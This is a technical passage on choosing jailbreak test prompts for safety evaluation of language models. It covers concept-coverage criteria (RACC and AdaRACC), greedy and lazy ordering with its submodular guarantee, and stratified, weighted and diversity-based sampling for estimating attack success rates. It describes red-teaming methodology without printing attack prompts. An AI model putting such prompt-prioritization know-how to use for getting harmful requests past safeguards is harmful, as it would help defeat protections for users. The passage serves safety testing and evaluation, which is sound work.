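FIC works like KMNC, but its ranges come from 100 prompts instead of the whole training set. Every prompt falls into one bin for each concept, so the first prompt in a suite always covers 64 of the 640 concept-bin combinations, or 10%. A later prompt can raise FIC by activating concepts more weakly than earlier prompts did. FIC therefore measures variety in activation strength, and a high gain doesn't necessarily mean that a prompt is especially harmful.

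### Three criteria for combinations

The other three criteria look at all 64 activations together, because a jailbreak prompt may combine concepts that earlier prompts activated only separately.

SCC divides the calibration prompts into M clusters with similar activations, by default 32. It assigns each test prompt to the cluster with the nearest center:

SCC = number of clusters with at least one prompt from S ÷ M

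With 100 calibration prompts, the average cluster contains only about three prompts. One test prompt can add at most one cluster per layer.

PCC counts pairs of concepts that the same prompt activates:

PCC = number of pairs i, j with f_i(x) > ε and f_j(x) > ε for the same x in S ÷ 2,016

There are 64 × 63 ÷ 2 = 2,016 possible pairs. The default ε is 2.5, half the SFC threshold. A prompt that activates 5 concepts covers 10 pairs, while one that activates 24 covers 276, so PCC strongly favors prompts that activate many concepts.

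CBC, or cluster boundary coverage, looks for prompts that do not fit well into any cluster. A prompt is a boundary case if its distance from the nearest center exceeds δ, by default 8.0:

CBC = number of clusters with a boundary case from S ÷ M

The first posted version of the paper, which called the method RACA, divides by the number of prompts in the suite instead. But the published CBC scores for Vicuna fit multiples of 1/128, as they would if each were a share of 32 clusters averaged over four layers, so the formula above probably produced the results. This matters for ranking because dividing by the number of prompts would let a new prompt lower the score even if it removed no coverage.

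### A worked example

Suppose a model has one layer and four concepts, and two invented prompts have these activations:

| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −7.0 |
| Prompt B | 2.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | −1.0 |

For SFC, a concept is covered only if its activation exceeds 5.0. Prompt A covers concept 1 and prompt B covers concept 2. SFC is 1/4 = 0.25 for prompt A alone and 2/4 = 0.50 for the two together.

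PCC counts a pair of concepts as covered when both activations exceed 2.5 on the same prompt. Four concepts make six possible pairs. Prompt A activates concepts 1 and 2, and prompt B activates concepts 2 and 3, so each covers one pair. PCC is 1/6 = 0.17 for prompt A alone and 2/6 = 0.33 for both prompts. The suite has activated concepts 1 and 3 separately, but that pair stays uncovered because no single prompt activated both.

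Because SFC has a higher activation threshold than PCC, a concept can be part of a covered pair without being covered itself. For example, concept 3's activation of 4.0 in prompt B is too weak for SFC but strong enough for PCC.

### Combining the criteria

Wei and colleagues combine the criteria into four ensemble scores. EI averages the percentage growth in the single-concept criteria SFC, TKFC and FIC, and EC does the same for SCC, PCC and CBC. ER averages all six. EN, the comparison score, averages the five neuron-level criteria.

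An average of percentage increases can mostly reflect one or two criteria. In the first version of the paper, the researchers added more harmful prompts to a SORRY-Bench suite for Vicuna. TKNP grew by 24.72% and TKNC by 15.37%, while NC, TFC and NLC each grew by about 1% or less. EN, the average of these five increases, was 8.27%, which was not close to any of them.

EN is also a weak baseline because of two of its components. NC was already at 0.99 or 1.00 in these suites before the researchers added any prompts, so it could hardly rise. TKNP has the same weight as the more dependable TKNC, even though it hardly distinguished paraphrases from attacks in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. A comparison with TKNC alone might be a fairer test of neuron-level criteria.

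### Automatic thresholds

The RACC criteria can also saturate. In the first version of the paper, the starting suites on Qwen-2.5-7b already had a PCC of 1.00 and an SFC of 0.99 or 1.00, so two of the six criteria were almost useless for choosing which prompt to add. On Vicuna, by contrast, PCC started at 0.45 or lower. The fixed thresholds of 2.5 and 5.0 are probably too low for Qwen's larger activations.

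The revised paper therefore includes AdaRACC, a set of rules for deriving each setting from the calibration set. In the table, n is the number of calibration prompts.

| Criterion | Default | AdaRACC rule | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFC | ε = 5.0 | 90th percentile of absolute activations | 3 to 8 |
| TKFC | k = 2 | directions needed to explain 95% of the variance, at least 2 | up to 5 |
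| FIC | 10 bins | √n, rounded up | 5 to 20 |
| SCC | 32 clusters | √(10n), rounded up | 16 to 64 |
| PCC | ε = 2.5 | 90th percentile of absolute activations | 1.5 to 4 |
| CBC | δ = 8.0 | average distance from the cluster center plus one standard deviation | 4 to 16 |

With 100 calibration prompts, the rules for FIC and SCC give 10 bins and 32 clusters, which are the same as the defaults. In the standard set-up, AdaRACC can therefore change only the other four settings.

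The allowed ranges are the values that Wei and colleagues had tried by hand, and AdaRACC moves any result outside a range to the nearest end of that range. This guards against extreme settings but limits how far the method can adapt. If the 90th percentile on some model were 40, SFC would still use a threshold of 8 and would probably be full from the start. Large differences in scale are plausible, since Zhou and colleagues needed NC thresholds that differed by a factor of 500 across their four models.

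The published rules for SFC and PCC are identical, although the paper describes the PCC threshold as tighter. The scores for Vicuna on SORRY-Bench imply an automatic threshold between 5 and 8 for SFC and between 2.5 and 4 for PCC. A single percentile can't produce both thresholds, even after AdaRACC applies the allowed ranges. The written rules may therefore not match the code, which is worth checking before trying to reproduce AdaRACC.

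### Arbitrary signs

PCA determines a line through the data but not which end of it is positive. If v_j is a valid direction, so is −v_j, and switching between them turns an activation of 7 into −7. Software usually picks the sign by a fixed convention, so repeated runs give the same sign, but the convention has nothing to do with safety.

The sign of a concept's direction affects SFC and PCC because only high positive activations pass their thresholds. In the worked example, prompt A has an activation of −7.0 on concept 4, the largest in the table in absolute terms, but it doesn't count toward either metric. Reversing the direction would make it 7.0. SFC for the two prompts would then rise from 0.50 to 0.75 and PCC from 0.33 to 0.67, with no change in the prompts or the model. TKFC also depends on the sign, since it ranks activations from highest to lowest. FIC, SCC and CBC do not, because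 reversing a direction only reverses the order of its bins and leaves all distances the same.

Both ends of a direction may be meaningful. For example, prompts about weapons could lie at one end and prompts about fraud at the other, and a one-sided threshold would then count only one of the topics. A simple fix would be to treat the two ends as separate items, giving SFC 128 items instead of 64. Using absolute activations would also remove the dependence on sign, but it would merge the two topics into one.

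AdaRACC introduces another mismatch by setting the SFC threshold from absolute activations but counting only positive activations above it toward coverage. The absolute values of 10% of the calibration activations exceed the threshold. If these are split evenly between positive and negative, only about 5% of all calibration activations count toward coverage.

### No benign prompts for contrast

The calibration set contains only harmful prompts. Researchers would normally find a direction that represents harmfulness by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. PCA on harmful prompts alone finds how they differ from one another, which could reflect their topic, length or wording. Centring adds to the problem because subtracting the average μ0 removes whatever all the harmful prompts have in common.

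The extraction procedure cannot guarantee that a "safety concept" responds only to unsafe requests. A direction that separates requests about weapons from requests about fraud could also respond to a harmless question about the history of the crossbow. In one OR-Bench suite, the prompt that added most to PCC was a mild question about protecting user data from hackers. It activated 24 concepts and so covered 276 concept pairs, about 14% of the total.

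Wei and colleagues check for this problem by adding benign prompts to their suites. A method can pass this check even if its directions were not built for it, because everyday instructions may lie far from all the topics in a harmful calibration set. Harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as the safe prompts in OR-Bench, would be a stricter test.

The lack of contrast may matter less for ranking than for detecting harm. If the evaluator counts distinct failures by harm category, directions that separate one harmful topic from another could be well suited to ranking. They are much less useful for predicting whether a prompt will get past the model's training, since the model may refuse one request about weapons and comply with another.

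## Ordering prompts by coverage gain

A coverage criterion scores a whole test suite. To rank individual prompts, an evaluator can measure how much the score rises when each one joins the suite. This rise is the coverage gain:

gain of p = coverage(S with p added) − coverage(S)

S holds the prompts chosen so far, plus any base set of prompts from earlier testing. Because the gain depends on S, the prompt with the highest gain in the pool can drop to zero gain once a similar prompt is added to S.

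### Thresholds, one-shot ranking and greedy ordering

The simplest way to use the gain is to go through the pool and keep only the prompts whose gain exceeds a threshold. Wei and colleagues did this in the first version of their paper, starting from a base set of 200 harmful prompts. After calibration, they set the threshold at 0.01 for the RACC scores and 0.0005 for the neuron-level score, so a threshold that suits one score can be useless for another.

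A threshold selects prompts without ranking them, and it is hard to control how many it selects. Suppose coverage starts at 0.80, the threshold is a gain of more than 0.01, and the evaluator updates coverage after accepting each prompt. Only 0.20 of coverage is left to gain, so fewer than 20 prompts can meet the threshold, however large the pool is.

One-shot ranking computes every candidate's gain once, against the same base set, and sorts the pool from highest to lowest. This is quick, but near-duplicates have nearly the same gain, so if one is at the top of the list, the others are too.

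Greedy ordering avoids this. The evaluator adds the prompt with the largest gain to S, recalculates the gains of the remaining prompts and picks again. A near-duplicate of the first choice now has a gain close to zero, so it drops down the list.

Software testers have long compared the last two methods in regression testing, which reruns old tests after a program changes to check that it still works. *Test case prioritization* (Elbaum, Malishevsky and Rothermel, 2002) describes running the more important tests first as a way to reduce the cost of regression testing. *To Be Optimal Or Not in Test-Case Prioritization* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues) reports that one company needed seven weeks to run the full test suite for a single product.

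Software testers call the two methods "total" and "additional" prioritization. Total prioritization ranks tests by how much code each one covers, which is one-shot ranking with an empty base set. Additional prioritization ranks tests by how much code each one adds to what earlier tests covered, which is greedy ordering. Hao and colleagues trace the additional method to an early paper by Rothermel and colleagues and say it is still very competitive with later techniques.

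Regression testers already know what each test covers from running it on the previous version of the program, but an evaluator of jailbreak prompts has to run a forward pass through the target model to find out. Zhou and colleagues proposed ordering prompts by coverage before RACC, using neuron-level coverage as the score.

### A six-prompt example

Suppose there are seven safety concepts and a pool of six prompts. The table shows how many new concepts each prompt would add at each step of a greedy ordering.

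| Prompt | Concepts it activates | Gain at the start | Gain after A | Gain after A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | chosen | chosen |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5, 6 | 2 | 2 | chosen |
| D | 4, 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Total ranking sorts prompts by their initial gains only. With ties broken alphabetically, the order is A, B, F, C, D, E. The first three prompts cover four of the seven concepts, because B and F repeat what A has covered. Greedy ordering picks A, C and E first, which cover all seven. The other three prompts then have no gain, and sorting them by total coverage makes the full order A, C, E, B, F, D.

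With a threshold of two new concepts, an evaluator who went through the pool alphabetically would keep only A and C, which together cover six concepts. The evaluator would drop E, the only prompt that activates concept 7. In reverse order, the evaluator would keep F and C, which cover five concepts.

How well each order finds failures depends on which prompts succeed. In one case, A, B and F reveal the same failure, while C and E each reveal a different one. In another, only B, D and F succeed, and each reveals a different failure. The table gives the APFD, which is higher when distinct failures appear earlier.

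| Prompts that reveal failures | Greedy order | Total order | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and F (the same failure), C, E | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| B, D, F (three different failures) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The greedy order is the best possible in the first case and the worst possible in the second. With a budget of three prompts, it finds all three failures in the first case and none in the second. Total ranking finds one failure in the first case and two in the second.

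Greedy ordering does badly in the second case because A and B activate almost the same concepts, but only B gets past the model's training. Once A is in the suite, B looks redundant. This could easily happen in a real pool, where two attacks on the same request may activate similar concepts even though only one works.

### Why the gains can only shrink

The six RACC criteria all work like the example. Each one assigns a prompt a fixed set of items and then counts the different items in the suite:

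| Criterion | Items a prompt covers | Total items over four layers |
|---|---|---|
| SFC | concepts activated above the threshold | 256 |
| TKFC | its two most active concepts | 256 |
| FIC | one activation bin for each concept | 2,560 |
| SCC | the nearest cluster | 128 |
| PCC | pairs of concepts activated together | 8,064 |
| CBC | the nearest cluster, if the prompt is far from its center | 128 |

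A prompt's items depend only on its own hidden states and the calibration set, so they stay the same whatever else is in the suite. Coverage is therefore monotone, meaning that adding a prompt can never lower it, because no item disappears. It is also submodular, meaning that a prompt's gain can never grow as the suite grows. The larger suite already covers everything the smaller one did, so the prompt has at most as many new items to add.

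Dividing by the fixed total number of items doesn't affect either property, and neither does averaging over layers or criteria. The CBC formula in the first version of the paper has no fixed total, so it is not monotone.

The ensemble scores EI, EC and ER average percentage growth. If the evaluator always measures that growth from the same base set, each criterion has a fixed weight and both properties hold. A criterion that starts at 0.45 has twice the weight of one that starts at 0.90. If the evaluator measures growth from the current suite at every step, the weights keep changing and the argument no longer applies. The evaluator also can't compute percentage growth from an empty suite, where coverage is zero.

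Not all neuron-level criteria are monotone. When Wei and colleagues added rewordings to a SORRY-Bench suite, NLC fell by 3.88% on Vicuna and 1.69% on Llama-2. EN, the neuron-level average, includes NLC, so it isn't guaranteed to be monotone or submodular.

### The 63% guarantee

Finding the set of B prompts with the highest coverage can require checking an enormous number of combinations. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*, proved that greedy choice comes reasonably close for any monotone submodular score that starts at zero:

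greedy coverage after B prompts ≥ (1 − 1/e) × best possible coverage with B prompts

Here e is about 2.718, so greedy ordering reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. With a base set, the same guarantee applies to the coverage gained beyond that set.

To prove this, let O be the best coverage that any B prompts can reach, and let c be the greedy coverage so far. Adding all the prompts in the best set would raise coverage from c to at least O. Because a prompt's gain can only shrink as others are added, at least one of those B prompts has a gain of at least (O − c)/B when added next. The greedy choice gains at least as much, so each step closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap. After B steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B times O, which is less than O/e.

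The guarantee is therefore somewhat stronger for small budgets, falling from 75% for two prompts to 70% for three and 63.6% for 50. *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) showed that no method using the same order of computation can guarantee more for submodular scores in general. One alternative in the paper tries every possible first prompt and completes each attempt greedily. With a budget of 50, this raises the guarantee only from 63.6% to 64.3% and takes about N times as much computation, where N is the size of the pool.

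Greedy ordering often does much better than its guarantee. Hao and colleagues used integer linear programming, an exact optimization method, to find the order with the best possible coverage curve for tests of ten programs. That order was only slightly better than the greedy one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Better coverage can mean fewer failures

The 63% guarantee applies to coverage, not to failures found. In the second case above, the greedy order covers every concept without revealing any failures.

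Hao and colleagues found that, for most of their programs, the order with the best coverage was significantly worse than the greedy order at finding faults early. In five more programs, they also tried an ideal order, which they could build only because they already knew which test revealed which fault. It covered code more slowly than the other two orders but found faults significantly faster.

They illustrate the problem with five tests of a program that has nine statements and five faults. One pair of tests covers all nine statements but detects only three faults. Another pair detects all five faults, although one test covers only four statements and the other only three.

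The connection is probably weaker still for jailbreaks. A test can't reveal a fault in code it never runs, so covering the code is necessary for finding its faults. Covering RACC's 64 concepts isn't necessary in the same way, since a prompt might succeed without strongly activating any of them. The case for greedy ordering by safety concepts therefore has to rest on experiments, and the guarantee adds little to it.

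A compromise may be safer than either extreme. *Bridging the Gap between the Total and Additional Test-Case Prioritization Strategies*, by Zhang, Hao and colleagues, reports that strategies between the two could find faults earlier than either. One such strategy halves a concept's value each time a prompt covers it, instead of cutting it to zero. With ties broken alphabetically, the six-prompt pool is then ordered A, C, B, D, E, F. Its APFD is 0.64 in the first case and 0.36 in the second, so it keeps only part of the greedy order's advantage but has a smaller loss. The score with halving is still monotone and submodular.

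### Ties and saturation

Greedy ordering can run into ties at its first step. With no base set, every prompt covers 64 FIC items, two TKFC items and one SCC item at each layer, so these three criteria can't separate candidates, and total ranking by any of them is no better than a random order. In a RACC case study, the top prompt for FIC scores 64, as any prompt would against an empty suite.

Ties return when coverage saturates, because no remaining prompt can add anything. Each prompt with a positive gain covers at least one new item, so there can't be more of these prompts than items. SCC has 128 items over the four layers. If an evaluator orders 1,000 prompts by SCC alone, at least 872 of them have no gain when selected, and the tie-break rule determines their order.

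A criterion can also be saturated from the start, as SFC and PCC are on Qwen. When Wei and colleagues added successful jailbreak prompts to the OR-Bench suite for this model, both scores grew by 0.00%, while SCC grew by 51%. An ensemble score on Qwen therefore ranks prompts almost entirely by the other four criteria.

A stricter definition of coverage leaves more room for further prompts to add to it. Averaged over the three models, SFC on SORRY-Bench started at 0.91 with an activation threshold of 3, 0.67 with a threshold of 5 and 0.36 with a threshold of 8. But with a very high threshold, most prompts may cover nothing and so tie at zero.

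Another remedy is to reset coverage when every gain is zero. The evaluator empties the list of covered items and starts a new round with the remaining prompts. In the six-prompt example, resetting after A, C and E gives the order B, D, F, because D adds more than F once B has been chosen. The reset must also clear the base set's coverage. Otherwise, if the base set alone has saturated the criterion, as on Qwen, every gain stays at zero.

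*Optimization of submodular functions*, a short mathematical note, points out that the tie-break rule does not affect the coverage guarantee. The rule can still affect the number of failures found. An evaluator who breaks ties at random should repeat the ordering several times and report the average and the spread, just as for a random sample.

### Batches and base sets

An evaluator can also rank batches of prompts, as in the revised RACC experiments. This needs fewer calculations, and a batch's gain is less sensitive to one unusual prompt. But larger random batches resemble one another more, so ranking them helps less.

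The gain of a batch must be calculated for the batch as a whole, because the gains of individual prompts can overlap. In the example, after A is chosen, C adds two concepts and D adds one, but C and D together add only two. Choosing the 50 prompts with the highest current gains ignores this overlap and can fill the next batch with rewordings of a single prompt.

The choice of base set can matter as much as the criterion. A concept counts as covered once any prompt in the base set has activated it, even if the model refused that prompt. The ranking then favors prompts that activate other concepts, although nobody has found a failure on the covered one and a different attack on the same topic might succeed. Limiting the base set to prompts that revealed failures would avoid this, but the evaluator would then run more tests on topics the model handles well. That may be acceptable for a safety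 test.

If the base set comes from another benchmark and its prompts are much longer or more elaborate than those in the pool, they may already cover most concepts and leave little to distinguish the candidates. Evaluators should therefore report the starting coverage along with the ranking.

### The procedure

The following steps order the prompts greedily by one criterion, with resets and random tie-breaks. To combine criteria, the evaluator can give each item a fixed weight and add up the weights instead of counting items.

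```
for each prompt p in the pool:
    run one forward pass on p
    items[p] = the items that p covers

covered = items that the base set covers
order = empty list

while the pool is not empty:
    for each prompt p left in the pool:
        gain[p] = number of items in items[p] but not in covered
    if every gain is 0 and covered is not empty:
        covered = empty set
        go back to the start of the loop
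    best = prompt with the largest gain (break ties at random)
    add best to the end of order
    add items[best] to covered
    remove best from the pool

run and judge the first B prompts in order
```

The model runs only in the first loop and the last line. The rest is simple counting, but choosing the first 1,000 of the 445,752 prompts in JailbreakDB takes about 445 million gain calculations if the evaluator recomputes every gain at each step.

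Most of these calculations are unnecessary. Since gains only shrink, an old gain is an upper limit on the current one. The evaluator can keep the prompts sorted by their old gains and recompute only the one at the top. If its new gain is still higher than the next prompt's old gain, that prompt is the best choice. Golovin and Krause (2011) credit this method, called lazy evaluation, to Minoux (1978), and write that it often makes the selection faster by several orders of magnitude with no loss of quality. After a reset, the old gains are no longer upper limits, so the evaluator must recompute them all once.

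Storage is not a problem either, since the concept activations for all of JailbreakDB take up only around 460 megabytes.

### When ranking pays for itself

Ranking the pool and testing the top B prompts takes N reading passes and B full tests, each with a generated response and a judgment. This nearly always takes less compute than running full tests on all N prompts, which an evaluator limited to B tests couldn't do anyway. For that evaluator, the right comparison is a random sample. It needs no reading passes, so the evaluator could use the compute for ranking to run more random tests.

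Let r be the cost of a reading pass, t the cost of a full test and K the number of extra tests needed to build the calibration set. Ranking pays for itself if:

D(B) with ranking > expected D(B + K + N × r/t) with random sampling

The ratio r/t varies a lot. A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it reads or writes, so for a prompt of 200 tokens and a response of 1,000, reading is about one sixth of the total. Reading usually takes an even smaller share of the running time, because the model writes each token in a separate pass. Judging the response adds work to the full test and lowers the ratio further.

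In the pool of 1,000 prompts discussed earlier, a random sample of 50 finds 3.8 of the ten kinds of failure on average. The table shows what random sampling finds if the money that ranking would have cost is also spent on it, assuming a calibration set is already available.

| Reading pass as a share of a full test | Extra random tests for the same money | Kinds that random sampling finds |
|---|---|---|
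| 1/6 | 167 | 7.4 |
| 1/50 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 | 3.8 |

In the first row, ranking is worth using only if it finds at least eight of the ten kinds in 50 prompts. In the last row, any real improvement over random sampling is enough.

Ranking is therefore most worthwhile when people judge the responses. If a judgment takes one minute and a reading pass takes a tenth of a second, reading all 1,000 prompts takes less time than judging two responses. With a small automatic judge and short responses, the evaluator may do better by running more random prompts instead of ranking.

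Ranking a larger pool takes more work even if the budget stays the same. At a ratio of 1/50, reading all of JailbreakDB takes as much work as about 8,900 full tests, which would be hard to justify for a budget of 1,000. The evaluator could instead draw 5,000 prompts at random and rank only those, which would take as much work as 100 tests. Like any random sample of that size, this one would miss some rare kinds of failure.

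The reading passes can also stop at layer 18 of 32, the last layer that RACC uses, skipping nearly half of the work. Removing exact duplicates from the pool beforehand takes almost no compute and saves a pass for each duplicate removed.

Calibration can cost more than ranking saves. With the 10% ASR assumed earlier, K is about 1,000, and an evaluator using random sampling could run the entire example pool for the same money. In that case, ranking makes sense only if the evaluator will reuse the calibration prompts many times. The evaluator can keep the prompts for a new version of the target model, but has to extract the concepts again and repeat every reading pass because the hidden states will have changed.

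## Random sampling and diversity-based selection

To rank prompts by coverage gain, an evaluator needs the target model's hidden states and a calibration set of harmful prompts. Random sampling and text-based diversity need neither, so they also work on closed commercial models. A coverage ranking has to outperform both to justify the extra work. Random sampling, unlike a coverage ranking, also gives an unbiased estimate of the attack success rate (ASR) on the whole pool.

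### Simple and stratified random samples

A simple random sample gives every prompt in the pool the same chance of selection, so it often misses rare kinds of failure. In the earlier pool of 1,000 prompts, a sample of 50 finds only about 3.8 of the ten kinds on average.

Stratified sampling gives the evaluator more control. The evaluator divides the pool into harm categories and draws a separate random sample from each one. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) used this method to choose 200 prompts for each type of attack, with larger categories getting more of them:

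n_h = N_h × n/N

Here N_h is the number of prompts in category h, N is the size of the pool, n is the total sample size, and n_h is the number of prompts to draw from that category.

Proportional sampling reproduces any category imbalance in the pool. An evaluator who wants more tests of the small categories can draw the same number of prompts from every category. Suppose a pool of 1,000 prompts has three categories with different failure rates, and the budget is 60 tests.

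| Category | Prompts in pool | Failure rate | Proportional sample | Equal sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 600 | 10% | 36 | 20 |
| Hate speech | 300 | 20% | 18 | 20 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 50% | 6 | 20 |
| Expected failures | | | 10.2 | 16 |

The ASR of the whole pool is 17%. The proportional sample has the same ASR on average, but the equal sample has an average ASR of 26.7% because it contains so many self-harm prompts. Weighting each category by its share of the pool corrects this:

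estimated ASR = sum over h of (N_h/N) × (failures in h ÷ n_h)

For the equal sample, that gives 0.6 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 17%.

Stratifying hardly makes the estimate more precise in this example. The standard error, which measures how far a typical sample's estimate is from the true value, is 4.7 percentage points for a simple random sample, 4.5 for the proportional stratified sample and 4.8 for the equal one. The better reason to stratify is to make sure small categories appear. A simple random sample of 60 has a 54% chance of missing a category with ten prompts. The proportional formula would give that category 0.6 of a prompt, so the evaluator should round up to one.

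Stratifying by harm category does not reduce repetition within a category. If most of the fraud prompts share one template, most of the fraud sample will too.

### Why a prioritized suite overstates the ASR

The ASR of a simple random sample is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the evaluator could have drawn equals the ASR of the whole pool. A single sample's ASR can still be noticeably higher or lower. In the earlier pool of 1,000 prompts, where 16.8% produce failures, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points for a sample of 50 prompts and 2.4 for a sample of 200.

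A ranking that puts failures first overstates the pool's ASR, and the better it is at finding failures, the larger the error. If 25 of its first 50 prompts succeed, the measured ASR is 50%, about three times the pool's true ASR, and repeating the test gives the same wrong figure.

The method of selecting real jailbreak prompts can greatly change the result. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary et al., 2025) chose 500 prompts from a single pool in several ways and ran them on ten models. The average ASR was 53.1% for a random choice and 81.8% for the prompts that had worked on the most other models. Someone who saw only the second figure could easily think these models are far less safe than they are on the pool as a whole.

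The distortion can be even larger for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of selecting tests. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) was the best at finding failures. It favors inputs whose hidden states are far from training examples of the predicted class but close to those of another class. About 84% of the inputs it selected were misclassified. Accuracy on those inputs differed from accuracy on the full test set by an average of 73 percentage points, compared with 2 points for random selection.

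Bias also makes it hard to compare models. A coverage ranking uses the target model's own hidden states, so two models get different test suites. One model may have a lower ASR because it is safer, or only because the ranking was worse at finding its failures. Running the same random sample on both models avoids this problem.

### Correcting the estimate with weights

An evaluator can favor promising prompts and still estimate the ASR of the whole pool by selecting prompts at random, with known probabilities that differ between prompts, and then weighting the results to correct for the unequal probabilities. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) developed this approach in *Active Testing* for evaluating machine-learning models when labels are expensive.

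Suppose a pool has ten prompts and the evaluator can test only one. Two prompts look promising, so the evaluator gives each of them a 30% chance of selection and each of the other eight a 5% chance. In fact, both promising prompts would succeed, and so would one of the others, so the pool's ASR is 30%. Without a correction, the test succeeds 30% + 30% + 5% = 65% of the time. The evaluator therefore multiplies the result by a weight:

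weight = 1 ÷ (N × q)

Here q is the chance of selecting that prompt. A success on a promising prompt counts as 1 ÷ (10 × 0.3) = 0.33, and a success on any other prompt counts as 2. The estimate averages 0.60 × 0.33 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30, the true ASR.

With a budget of M prompts, the chances change after every draw because the pool gets smaller. Kossen and colleagues use a weight that takes this into account:

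v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1]

In this formula, q_m is the evaluator's probability of selecting the prompt it chose at step m. The estimated ASR is the average of v_m × y over the M tests, where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If every remaining prompt is equally likely to be selected, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1), every weight v_m is 1, and the estimate is the ordinary ASR.

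Well-chosen probabilities can make the estimate more precise than simple random sampling. If the evaluator in the example knew which three prompts would succeed and gave each a one-in-three chance, the weight would always be 0.3, so a single test would give exactly the right answer. In practice, Kossen and colleagues use a second model, a surrogate, to predict where the target model is likely to be wrong.

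Poorly chosen probabilities can make the estimate much worse. In the ten-prompt example, a success on a prompt with a 0.1% chance of selection would have a weight of 100, giving an estimated ASR of 10,000%. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the evaluator would learn very little from a single draw.

The weights can't correct for a greedy ordering, because it has no randomness. Prompts below the cutoff have no chance of selection, so the results contain no information about them. The evaluator could instead draw prompts with probabilities based on their coverage gain, plus a small constant so that even prompts with no gain have some chance. It would be simpler to spend part of the budget on a random sample, report the ASR for that sample, and spend the rest on the top-ranked prompts to look for more kinds of failure.

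Active testing also works on large language models, at least for classification. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used it to evaluate Llama-2 models on four tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The surrogate was a language model with a few labeled examples in its prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked for a target ten times its size. With budgets of up to 400 labels, active testing typically had 32% lower estimation error than random sampling.

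One combination of models did poorly on the sentiment task, and Berrada and colleagues traced this to many incorrect labels in the dataset. Judges of jailbreak responses also make mistakes, so the same problem could arise in jailbreak testing. The evaluator would also need a surrogate to predict which jailbreak prompts will succeed, which is harder than predicting the label of a sentence.

*AcTracer* (2024) is closer to RACC in the information it uses, selecting tests based on a language model's hidden states and its confidence in its output. But it selects a subset that represents the whole test set, while RACC selects prompts that add something new. *AcTracer* estimated performance better than existing methods on most of the datasets tested.

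### Choosing prompts that differ from one another

Diversity-based selection uses an encoder to turn each prompt into a vector, called an embedding. The evaluator then chooses prompts whose embeddings are spread out.

Farthest-first selection does this one prompt at a time. It starts with any prompt, then repeatedly adds the one that is farthest from its nearest neighbor among the prompts already chosen:

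next prompt = the p with the largest value of [smallest d(p, s) over all s in S]

S is the set chosen so far, and d is the distance between two embeddings. Suppose a pool has five prompts and the evaluator starts with A. For simplicity, each embedding here is a single number, though real embeddings have hundreds. The last three columns show each prompt's distance from the nearest chosen prompt.

| Prompt | Position | After A | After A and E | After A, E and D |
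|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fraud request | 0 | chosen | chosen | chosen |
| B: rewording of A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: hate speech request | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| D: weapons request | 7 | 7 | 7 | chosen |
| E: soup recipe request | 20 | 20 | chosen | chosen |

The order is A, E, D, C, B. Farthest-first correctly leaves the rewording until last, but it puts the soup recipe second because that is the most unusual prompt in the pool. With a budget of two prompts, the evaluator would use half of it on a harmless one.

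Like greedy coverage, farthest-first has a mathematical guarantee. After B choices, the largest distance from any prompt to its nearest chosen prompt is at most twice the smallest possible with B prompts. To see why, call this distance r. The B chosen prompts and the prompt farthest from them are all at least r apart. With any other choice of B prompts, two of these B + 1 prompts must share the same nearest choice, and at least one of the two is r/2 or more away from it. This holds for straight-line distance and for the angle between embeddings. As with coverage, the guarantee does not extend to the number of failures the prompts reveal.

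Cluster-then-pick divides the embeddings into B clusters and takes the prompt nearest the center of each. It favors typical prompts over extreme ones, but an outlier can still form its own cluster. With two clusters, the usual algorithm would put A, B, C and D in one and the soup recipe in the other. The method also doesn't rank the prompts it picks, so changing the budget can change every choice. Drawing prompts at random within each cluster instead makes this a form of stratified sampling, and the weighted formula above then gives an unbiased estimate of the ASR.

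Geometric diversity scores a whole set of prompts at once. The evaluator scales every embedding to length 1 and puts the similarities between all pairs of prompts in a square table, with 1s on the diagonal. The score is the determinant of that table. For two prompts with similarity s, it is:

1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s²

Two near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.95 score 0.0975, while two unrelated prompts with a similarity of 0.1 score 0.99. The score for a larger set is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span, and near-duplicates flatten that shape. Adding a third prompt with a similarity of 0.1 to both near-duplicates gives a score of only 0.0965, whereas three prompts with pairwise similarities of 0.1 score 0.972.

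The determinant is always zero for a set with more prompts than the embedding has dimensions. An evaluator with a 384-dimensional encoder therefore can't use it directly to compare sets of 500 prompts. Adding a small constant to the diagonal or selecting in smaller batches avoids this.

### Distance compared with concept coverage

A prompt can be far from the others for any reason, including its language, length or subject. Under SFC, the soup recipe has no gain unless it strongly activates a new safety concept. Concept coverage is therefore less likely to favor benign outliers, but it can still select them because RACC's calibration set contains no harmless prompts. Of the RACC criteria, CBC is the most like farthest-first, since it rewards prompts far from the calibration clusters.

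Selecting by distance needs no calibration set, and it does not saturate while the pool still contains new texts. The prompt order is also the same for every target model, so the evaluator can compute it once and compare models on identical prompts. But the order can't adapt to differences between the models. The encoder may place two prompts far apart even though the target model processes them in much the same way.

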